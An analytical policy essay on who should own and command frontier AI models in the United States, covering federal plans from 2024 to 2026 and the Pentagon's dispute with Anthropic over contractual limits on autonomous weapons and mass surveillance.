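Schmidt also founded and chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that had given the president nearly opposite advice two months earlier. SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a six-page memo, proposes several Manhattan-style programs at once, arguing that AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did, so the country can afford more than one attempt. One program would be a cluster of AI computers on a military base in the Washington area, led by a general under the president's AI czar. A national infrastructure bank would lend to large projects and take equity in them. The National Security Council would prepare options for destroying or delaying AGI systems that other countries had turned against the United States.

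The plan's stated aim is to win a competition with China, and it contains no legitimacy claim. The government would clearly command the military cluster, but ownership is left unclear. The programs would be "acquiring AGI platforms and applications", which could mean anything from licensing software to seizing a lab. On the largest question it raises, the plan has only a single bullet point near the end, headed "The Nationalization Issue", requesting that the government clarify the roles of the public and private sectors.

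*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) replied directly to the Commission with a fuller case for partnership. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, was a RAND fellow who worked on the exercises there, and Craig Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4% of national income a year, equivalent to $100 billion today, and thought the country should copy Apollo.

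Chessen and Martell argue that AGI will be useful in thousands of ways, so the country that uses it most widely will gain most. People adopt technology they trust, and they distrust what soldiers build in secret. Nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, by their count, yet it lost the public's confidence, partly because of its association with the bomb. A contest in giant construction projects would also favor China, which was planning 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. Chessen and Martell want Washington to fund what companies neglect instead, including safety research, shared data, unfashionable technical approaches and electricity. They also object to a secret central program on grounds of legitimacy, because democracy depends on spreading power out and such a program would put it in a few hands.

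The proposal for an open, Apollo-style program assumes that AGI is not a "wonder weapon" that wins wars by existing, which directly contradicts the forecast behind the ownership form of the legitimacy claim. If that assumption is wrong, an open program would spread the weapon. As a partial hedge, the proposal calls the most expensive models national assets that need protection from theft, so the program would keep some secrets. It doesn't say who should own the models the program produced, or who should have the final say on military use.

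By late 2025 supporters of partnership could point out that the labs no longer needed the Commission's money. *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), in Foreign Affairs, observed that investors were funding AI on a scale that would once have required a government, but that the companies lacked enough energy. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, in the Washington Examiner, proposed the government as a security partner for the labs. Its model was the program that sped up Covid vaccines in 2020, in which companies owned the vaccines and sold the doses, and public authorities decided who got them first.

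### Owning a model and commanding its use

The vaccine program separated two powers that the Manhattan Project had joined. The proposals differ a good deal in whether they do the same.

| Proposal | Who owns the models | Who decides on military use | Main grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sitaraman and Pascal | Government owns some, companies the rest | Government for its own models; unsettled for those it buys | Legitimacy, safety |
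| *Soft Nationalization* | Companies | Government, increasingly | Race (as a forecast) |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Unsettled; investors share profits | Officials under elected leaders | Security, race |
| Forethought | Several companies, tentatively | Unsettled | Concentration of power |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No change proposed | No change proposed | Race, safety |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | Unsettled | President and military | Race |
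| Chessen and Martell | Unsettled | Unsettled | Public trust, race |

*Soft Nationalization* separates ownership from control most explicitly. *America's Superintelligence Project* builds the same separation into its funding, so investors could profit from a model without any say over its use in a cyberattack. Sitaraman and Pascal would give the government control by having it own the system. When the government has to buy, they rely on competition to keep any supplier from dictating terms. Their equal-treatment rule would not help much against a developer that forbids every customer to build autonomous weapons, because that developer treats the Pentagon like everyone else.

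Hadshar and Davidson's reasoning suggests a reason not to give the government full command. If independent companies are a safeguard against a coup, a company's ability to refuse an order may be useful. People who hold the use form of the legitimacy claim consider such a refusal an abuse.

In its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to decide how it used the company's models but did not need to own them. *AI Companies and the State*, a March 2026 statement from Boston Global Forum, likewise had companies leading innovation and governments keeping the decisions on defense. Cheng and Katzke had foreseen a fight over permitted uses, but they listed bans on autonomous weapons and certain kinds of surveillance as restrictions the government might impose. In 2026, Anthropic instead insisted on limits of this kind, and the Pentagon wanted them removed.

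## Federal plans from the October 2024 memorandum to the Genesis Mission

President Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024. The Trump administration published an action plan in July 2025, and President Trump created the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Under all three, private companies continue to build the most capable models, and the government buys, tests and protects those models. Neither president used these documents to argue that a company has no right to own such a model.

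### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden signed his nearly 40-page memorandum less than four weeks before the US-China Commission called for a Manhattan Project-style program. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called it by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind to date.

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden conceded that the recent shift in AI had "occurred mostly outside of Government" and that much of the expertise was in the private sector. He planned to leave frontier research to companies and have the government help them by speeding up permits for data centers and power lines, admitting skilled immigrants and guarding against foreign spies. His stated reason was the race argument, that the United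 States would otherwise lose ground to its competitors.

The memorandum allowed for some public computing. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned a computing facility, and to build facilities that could handle frontier models "where appropriate". This was much less than the public option that Sitaraman and Pascal had proposed a month or two earlier.

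Biden gave the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies volunteered them. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of what models could do in cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would do the same for nuclear risks. If the institute or another agency found a model dangerous, the institute would send the developer the findings and any recommendations, but it could not stop the release. People who hold the release form of the legitimacy claim would therefore have found little in the plan to satisfy them.

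The White House told agencies using military AI to respect the president's authority as commander in chief "to decide when to order military operations", and to keep AI within a human chain of command. This is step 1 of the legitimacy claim. The risks Biden listed included officers who trust a model too much, poor training data, leaks of classified information and tampering by adversaries, but not suppliers that forbid certain uses of their AI.

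Biden's officials set the limits in a companion framework, which sorted government uses of AI into prohibited and "high-impact" ones, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies. One prohibited use was taking people out of the president's decisions to launch nuclear weapons. High-impact uses needed testing, human oversight and trained staff, though Breaking Defense noted that an agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards in writing and would have to review the waiver every year. The government could therefore lift its own limits without asking anyone, whereas it would need the seller's agreement to remove a usage restriction from a contract.

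The memorandum's public text gives the government no prior claim on private computers or models, but its classified annex could contain one. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the Defense Production Act to compel companies to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office but left the memorandum in place until June 2026.

### The AI Action Plan

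In July 2025, the Trump White House presented *America's AI Action Plan* as a way to win "a race to achieve global dominance". The plan calls for "private sector-led innovation" and treats regulation as the main obstacle to it.

The plan, whose full text AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". The sentence appears in a passage about open-weight models and may mainly concern the choice between open and closed ones. Read literally, though, it rejects the release form of the legitimacy claim. Trump's own executive order on government access to models before their release came eleven months later.

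The AI Action Plan was more demanding about what the government buys. It recommended that agencies buy a language model only if its developer keeps it objective and "free from top-down ideological bias". This is still partnership, because a company could refuse and lose the sale. But the condition affects how a company trains its product, and the administration evidently considered it normal for a buyer and a seller to bargain over what a model will and won't do.

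America's AI Action Plan also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and anywhere else "where lives are at stake". Anthropic later gave unreliability as a reason for keeping its ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The administration could agree that models are unpredictable and still argue that commanders, with proper testing, should judge when a weapon is reliable enough.

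The section on the Pentagon is mostly about speed. The Pentagon was to train its workforce, set up a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems, and list the tasks that AI could take over. Once it had automated a task successfully, it was to make the change permanent as quickly as practicable. That would leave the armed forces relying on commercial models for daily work, but the section does not cover what should happen if a supplier objects to one of the tasks.

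The same section contains the strongest claim on private property in any of the three documents. Under the AGORA text, the Pentagon would seek agreements with cloud providers and other owners of computing infrastructure to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". Defense One (2025) highlighted this clause and quoted its stated purpose, which was to let the Pentagon use AI fully in a significant conflict.

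The clause only recommends agreements, which companies can decline. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet has worked in a similar way since the 1950s. Airlines promise planes for emergencies and get access to the military's peacetime business in return. The Defense Production Act already lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders without a company's consent. An agreement made in advance would mainly settle practical questions, such as which customers lose their machines, how fast, and what the Pentagon pays. The clause does not specify any of these, or what counts as an emergency.

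Priority access also covers only computers, not the models that run on them. In a war, the Pentagon could take over a data center that an AI company was renting, which might halt the training of that company's next model. It would still need the company's consent or some other legal power to get a license for the current model or to set aside any usage restriction in an existing contract.

### The Genesis Mission

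Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. In the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) repeated the comparison in its subheading, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* included it in its opening paragraph. The Energy Department and its national laboratories grew out of the wartime project, but Trump compared only the urgency and ambition and did not propose the wartime arrangements for ownership or secrecy.

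The aims also differed. The US-China Commission had wanted a program to acquire AGI, a term that does not appear in the order, while Trump wanted to apply AI to science. The goal was to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Crossan and Franco (2025), in *Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery, National Security, Energy Dominance*, reported that the department would concentrate on the three areas in their title. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems in fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors.

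To work on these problems, the department would build the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect supercomputers, datasets, models and robotic laboratories. Researchers would train models on the scientific data that federal agencies have collected over decades. AI agents would use those models to form hypotheses, simulate the results and direct experiments in the robotic laboratories. The new data would go back into the platform. Trump wanted a first version working on at least one problem within 270 days, by late August 2026.

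**The computers** the order relies on are both publicly and privately owned. They include the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud services and whatever industry partners can offer. In October 2025, a month before the order, the Energy Department announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The terms were nearly the reverse of the wartime arrangement at Oak Ridge. A department official said the government would host the machines, the companies would supply them and the capital, and both sides would share the computing time.

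Contributors keep the data they provide. The government mainly contributes federal datasets, which Federal Register text describes as the world's largest such collection. Companies and universities can add proprietary data, with legal protection for their intellectual property.

Ownership of new models is still unsettled. Trump told the energy secretary to write "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of whatever the Mission produces, including discoveries from experiments that an AI directed. The government, a partner, or both might therefore own a new model for designing alloys. The order does not transfer ownership of any model that a company already has. If a laboratory uses Claude or ChatGPT on the platform, the developer still owns it, and the contract sets the terms of use.

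The Genesis Mission order names no partner companies. On December 18, 2025, the Energy Department announced voluntary agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The order relies on funding, prizes and access to federal data to attract companies, and it includes no power to requisition anything from those that decline to join. Partners must accept security vetting and export controls, which are ordinary requirements for work at a national laboratory.

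Trump also did not have funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A president cannot appropriate funds, and the order repeatedly makes its tasks "subject to available appropriations". In substance, the Genesis Mission looks more like the open scientific program that Chessen and Martell recommended than the crash program they argued against.

The Genesis Mission order does not start the government project that Aschenbrenner predicted, because it gives the state no command over the frontier developers. Its stated reason is a "race for global technology dominance", which repeats the race argument.

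### Four agreements with the Pentagon

By then the Pentagon had been working with the same four developers for several months. On July 14, 2025, nine days before the Action Plan came out, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to "leading U.S. frontier AI companies" (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) listed the recipients as xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agreement could pay up to $200 million. The companies stayed private and could have refused, and the Pentagon avoided depending on any one of them.

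The Pentagon bought Anthropic's models despite the company's restrictions on their use. The clearest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the lawsuit that later grew out of the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

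With these two restrictions in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work. The two-year Pentagon agreement followed in July, and in August the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not then see the restrictions as a sign of a security risk.

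A facility clearance is weak evidence of whether the Pentagon liked the contract terms, because it mainly concerns foreign ownership, the reliability of key staff and the protection of secrets. The July agreement is better evidence, because a buyer who finds a term intolerable normally objects before signing. Even so, the companies whose platforms carried Claude were the ones that had agreed to the usage policy, and senior officials may not have given it much thought. The record shows that the Pentagon tolerated the restrictions for a time, but not that it accepted a vendor's right to impose them.

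Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the policy's restrictions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not access the scores. If an officer had used Claude for something the policy prohibited, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak or a newspaper, and could then have complained, sued or declined to renew the contract.

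### Whose rules apply after the sale

By the end of 2025 the government had plans for buying models quickly and keeping them secure, but no public rule on whether a supplier's terms bind the armed forces. The question hardly comes up with a jet engine, because the military owns the engine after the sale. An AI developer normally keeps ownership of its model and licenses its use, and software licenses routinely restrict what users can do. The Pentagon could argue that a lawful military order overrides the license, while the developer could argue that the Pentagon had agreed to the license's terms.

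In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with an "all lawful uses" term. Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy extended that term to every AI contract in January 2026.

Trump gave a fuller answer in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum on June 5. He attributed Americans' trust in the military to a chain of command that starts with "our democratic process", which is closer to the legitimacy claim than anything in the three earlier documents. Agencies must now ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these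 policies. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year.

It is unclear whether this covers a usage restriction. Anthropic could not turn Claude Gov off and had only its customers' promise to follow its restrictions. Such a promise gives a company the "capability to prevent use" of a system only on a broad reading, which counts the company's ability to sue over a breach. The instruction to remove such capabilities "through contractual clauses or other means" supports that reading, because it suggests that the White House had contracts in mind.

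Two former officials assessed the new memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum settled who controls a system after delivery, but not whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what the system may lawfully do. Nguyen wanted Congress to decide. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, saw more continuity with the 2024 memorandum than the White House admitted, since both rely on a human chain of command. He was less sure that this administration would respect outside checks on its power.

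When Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum, he also rescinded its "associated guidance", which appears to include the framework of prohibited uses. A developer can cite this as a reason to put limits in a contract, because a president can unilaterally revoke limits that the executive sets for itself. The government can cite it as an example of accountability, because voters elected a new president, who changed the rules, and they have no comparable way to change a company's terms of service. A statute would partly address both concerns, since elected legislators would write it and a president could not repeal it alone.

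## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits, December 2025 to March 2026

The Pentagon first asked Anthropic for an "all lawful uses" term because it wanted Claude on GenAI.mil. The department expanded its request before the end of 2025. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), it now wanted the company to drop its usage policy for every current and future deployment of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. From December 4 to March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about these two restrictions by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive.

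The fullest account of the talks is the August 2026 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic won most of the case, and the judge interpreted motives in its favor, but the government did not dispute most of the chronology.

### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons was mainly about Claude's reliability. A language model generates text by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and some will be confidently wrong. Anthropic had not trained or tested Claude to wage lethal warfare without human oversight. But Amodei did not oppose such weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove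 critical for our national defense". He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help it make the models more reliable.

Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was mostly about the law. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record reveals little, and no agency has enough analysts to piece together millions of them, but a capable model could do so automatically for everyone. He wrote that where such surveillance is legal, it is "only because the law has not yet caught up". He also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user had intended.

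The legitimacy claim is much stronger against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit. It is ordinary for a manufacturer to refuse to certify its product for a dangerous job, and a better model could remove that objection to use in weapons. A better model would only make surveillance more effective. On surveillance, Anthropic had decided that Congress had left a gap in the law and that the company would not help the government use that gap. In an email of January 15, Amodei described both limits as coming from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", which is a fair description of the weapons limit but strained for the surveillance limit.

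### The phone call during a missile attack

Michael later accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The accusation stems from a hypothetical question asked at a meeting on December 4.

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse if Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei said that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defense. A spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said that every draft contract Anthropic proposed had allowed missile defense.

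The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) gives a defense official's slightly different version, which involves an intercontinental missile and a January meeting. In the official's paraphrase, the answer was "You could call us and we'd work it out". In a sworn declaration of March 24, Michael dated the meeting to December 4 and said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that nobody had raised an approval role during the negotiations, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic court filing reveals Pentagon said both sides were "very close"* (2026). The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

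Even if Michael remembered the meeting correctly, he described a request for an exception to a contract term, not a veto. Suppose the contract bars Claude from controlling an interceptor without a person involved, and an officer calls Anthropic to ask for an exception. If the company agrees, the officer can do more than the contract otherwise allows. If it refuses, or nobody answers, the officer still has the rights that the Pentagon accepted when it signed, and can fire the interceptor with other software or with a person approving the shot. A veto would let Anthropic prevent the shot altogether, and no one has produced a contract draft giving it that power.

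The Pentagon has a good reply, which is that the difference between a veto and an exception matters little in a missile attack. A commander has only minutes to act, and one who has built a defense around Claude can't switch to something else, so a company that is slow to say yes has much the same effect as one that says no. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. This is a convincing argument against exceptions that need a phone call, but not against exceptions that the parties write into the contract beforehand, which is what Anthropic says it offered.

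Michael seems to have disliked those too. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes his email to Amodei: "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". The remark makes most sense if Anthropic had proposed to treat defensive systems differently, so it somewhat supports the company's account. Michael's objection also has substance, since the same sensors and software can guide an interceptor or a strike, and officers would have to classify a mission as defensive or offensive before they knew whether they could use Claude for it.

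### Hegseth's January memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He told his acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

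The memorandum does not contain the legitimacy claim. Hegseth cited the president's AI policy and funding from Congress, but he did not discuss whether the government or a company should decide how the armed forces use a model. He argued instead for speed, calling military AI a race, asking for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The instruction on usage limits appears in a paragraph headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", next to a ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'". In January, then, Hegseth objected to usage restrictions because they would slow the armed forces down and because he associated them with a political outlook he disliked. Officials made the argument about democracy publicly in February, after newspapers had reported the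 dispute with Anthropic.

The later argument may still be sincere. People often state a principle only after someone challenges it, and few would expect to find political theory in a procurement memorandum. The Philadelphia Inquirer also cited a source who said Michael had argued in the internal discussions that the government should have the final say. But the policy came first, and the race argument was enough to produce it.

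### The question about Venezuela

In January, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. They had access to Claude through Palantir, whose platform makes it available on classified networks. Albergotti reported that an Anthropic employee afterwards asked Palantir what part Claude had played. According to his report, a senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

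In court, Michael described what appears to be the same episode. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a software vendor. The judge noted that the record does not show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use. Before the government acted against Anthropic, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to this use of Claude.

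The question alarmed the Pentagon because it had few alternatives. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was the only AI model authorized in classified settings until shortly before the break. Michael recalled asking himself "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight. He took this to Hegseth, and said that learning how heavily they depended on one supplier was a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders.

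That worry was reasonable, but it is separate from the legitimacy claim. The Pentagon would have had the same problem with a government laboratory whose model was unreliable, and it could solve it by buying a second model. The two concerns became linked because Anthropic's terms mattered more while no other supplier could do the work. By late February the Pentagon was well on the way to a solution. Officials said xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified systems and other companies were close to agreeing.

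### "That is not democratic"

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on February 15 that officials were considering ending the relationship. Michael then made the government's case at a microelectronics conference, in a mostly friendly tone. He called Anthropic one of several "national champions" and said he wanted it to succeed.

Michael, the Pentagon's CTO, told reporters that "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*. He said the Pentagon would not let a company dictate "a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", and added, "That is not democratic." This is probably the best statement of the use form of the legitimacy claim that any official made during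 the dispute. It does not depend on China, on Anthropic's politics or on Claude being a decisive weapon. Michael argued only that drawing the lines was not Amodei's job, and did not argue that they were in the wrong place. He also accepted that military AI needs guardrails, provided they suit military work.

Congress had not required AI developers to accept "any lawful use". A law that permits the government to do something does not oblige a private company to help. For example, the government may buy location records, but a data broker may decline to sell them. The "any lawful use" requirement came from Hegseth's memorandum, and most of the rules on autonomous weapons that Michael cited are the department's own regulations, which it can rewrite. Still, Hegseth serves an elected president, and a new president could replace him. The memorandum therefore has a democratic legitimacy that a company's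 usage policy lacks, though less than Michael's account of bills and signatures suggests.

Michael also said that a company cannot sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing "Department of War things". This is a customer's complaint that a product is no use to it, and the normal remedy is to buy a different one.

### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon on February 24. According to Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses", although his own memorandum had allowed the department until July to change its contracts.

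He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act instead, declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to provide Claude without the limits. Axios reported that using the act would mean forcing Anthropic to tailor its model to the military's needs. That would go well beyond the act's best-established power, which is to require companies to fill government orders first. The Philadelphia Inquirer found experts split on whether the law could apply.

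Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", and they do require officials to give reasons both for keeping Claude and for removing it. To compel Anthropic under the act, they would have to say that the country's defense needs Claude. To exclude the company, they would have to find that Claude endangers the systems it runs on and that no milder measure would reduce the danger.

After the meeting, a senior Pentagon official told reporters that the department would carry out both threats. Hegseth may have meant them only as alternatives in bargaining, intending to carry out just one.

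The most charitable reading is that a supplier can be both indispensable and dangerous to depend on. A city with one unreliable water company might force it to keep pumping while the city digs its own wells. Officials talked about Anthropic this way. One told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to the company only because "we need them and we need them now".

But the supply chain law does not fit this reading, because Congress wrote it for the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system or secretly plant something harmful in it. An official who really suspected Anthropic of that would not order it to retrain a model for use in weapons, since retraining would give a saboteur the best opportunity. The water company comparison is a good argument for finding a second supplier quickly, but it gives no reason to call the existing one a saboteur.

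The threats also differ in how they would address the legitimacy claim. Compulsion would have let the government decide how to use Claude, under a law that elected legislators passed without AI models in mind. Exclusion would leave Anthropic's terms unchanged and remove the customer who objected to them. The use form of the claim covers only systems that the armed forces have bought, so ending the contract would have satisfied it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "The solution to that problem is to cancel the contract".

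### What remained in dispute after February 26

On the night of February 25, the Pentagon sent Anthropic a proposal that CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use* described as its last. The next day Amodei told Michael that the department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", and published a refusal saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He also wrote that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

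By then the two sides agreed on much. Both said the department makes military decisions. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. Amodei said the department was entitled to choose another contractor, and promised to help it switch without disrupting operations.

Amodei and Hegseth could each sincerely sign the sentence about private companies, but they still disagreed about what counts as a military decision. If a commander wanted drones that choose their own targets, Amodei would say that sending them is the military decision, and that Anthropic has decided only that Claude will not be the software inside them. Hegseth would say that choosing the software is part of how the military fights, so a supplier that rules out its product for the job has made part of the military decision.

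Whose view is more plausible depends on how easily the commander can get another model, and in February 2026 that was becoming easier.

The parties also disagreed about whether the Pentagon should put its stated intentions into the contract. If it did not intend to use the technology in either of the prohibited ways, it would have lost little by agreeing not to. Parnell in effect answered that the department should not need a company's permission for anything lawful, whether or not it planned to do it. Amodei worried that the government's intentions could change, and that the law would not then prevent some kinds of surveillance. Unlike a statement on social media, a contract term would bind the Pentagon until both parties agreed to change it, which is why Anthropic wanted the term and the Pentagon objected to it.

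By the end of the negotiations, the two sides may have disagreed over only a few words. TechYes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal* quotes an internal memo in which Amodei wrote that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's current terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found this "very suspicious" because the phrase described exactly the use that worried Anthropic most. This is one side's account, from a memo in which Amodei was angry about much else. If this account is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to accept some usage limits from a supplier, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that no company may set any. It also suggests that surveillance was a harder issue than autonomous weapons, although most of the public argument treated it as secondary.

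Michael publicly replied on the evening of the refusal that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted "to try to personally control the US Military".

### "Unelected tech executives"

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted that the United States would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights, and that Anthropic was trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

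A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote in a post that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

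The phrase about unelected executives is the plainest form of the legitimacy claim. Neither Amodei nor Hegseth was elected, but an elected president appointed Hegseth and can dismiss him. The charge that Anthropic had asked for a veto over military operations is a factual one, and the evidence for it is thin. Anthropic had asked for two general limits, set in advance and the same for every operation, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. Almost everyone would agree that a company should not have such a veto, and Anthropic accepted that principle. By calling the limits a veto, Hegseth could use the principle as if it settled their disagreement over contract terms.

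Hegseth's version of the claim also left out Congress, which Michael had put first as the body that writes the rules everyone else follows. Trump and Hegseth placed the decision with the president, and with the people through him. Someone who holds Michael's version can consistently think that Congress should restrict AI surveillance and that the president should obey, but it is less clear who could legitimately restrain the president under Hegseth's version.

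The penalties went much further than the claim could justify. A principle about who commands the armed forces supports refusing to buy a model that comes with conditions. It has no bearing on whether the Treasury or the Federal Housing Finance Agency may use Claude for office work, yet both announced that they were dropping it. Nor is it a reason for a firm that sells boots to the Pentagon to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Those measures make sense as punishment or as a warning to other developers. In the debate over government control, this counts as a harsh form of conditional control, because Anthropic remained private and could refuse, but estimated that refusing would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

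### The designation of March 3

The Pentagon needed a finding of risk to make a formal designation. Michael supplied it in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, the first business day after Hegseth's post, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The Next Web noted that his financial disclosures showed he had held stock in xAI, a rival of Anthropic.

In the memorandum, Michael turned the legitimacy claim into a security finding. He wrote that by insisting on terms stricter than the law, Anthropic was trying to "grant itself an operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. According to Michael, the company's terms had created a danger that grew with its supposed approval role. The danger grew again when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press during private talks and its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He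 also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during combat.

Most of this is about Anthropic's attitude. A company that argues openly for a contract term is stubborn, which is some reason to expect further disagreements but little reason to expect secret sabotage. A saboteur would do better to sign whatever the Pentagon wanted. Michael's fear that a supplier could disable its model would have been a strong ground for the designation if Anthropic had been able to do so, but the government later stopped relying on that point. In August the district court held the designation unlawful, and related litigation was still going on in November (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

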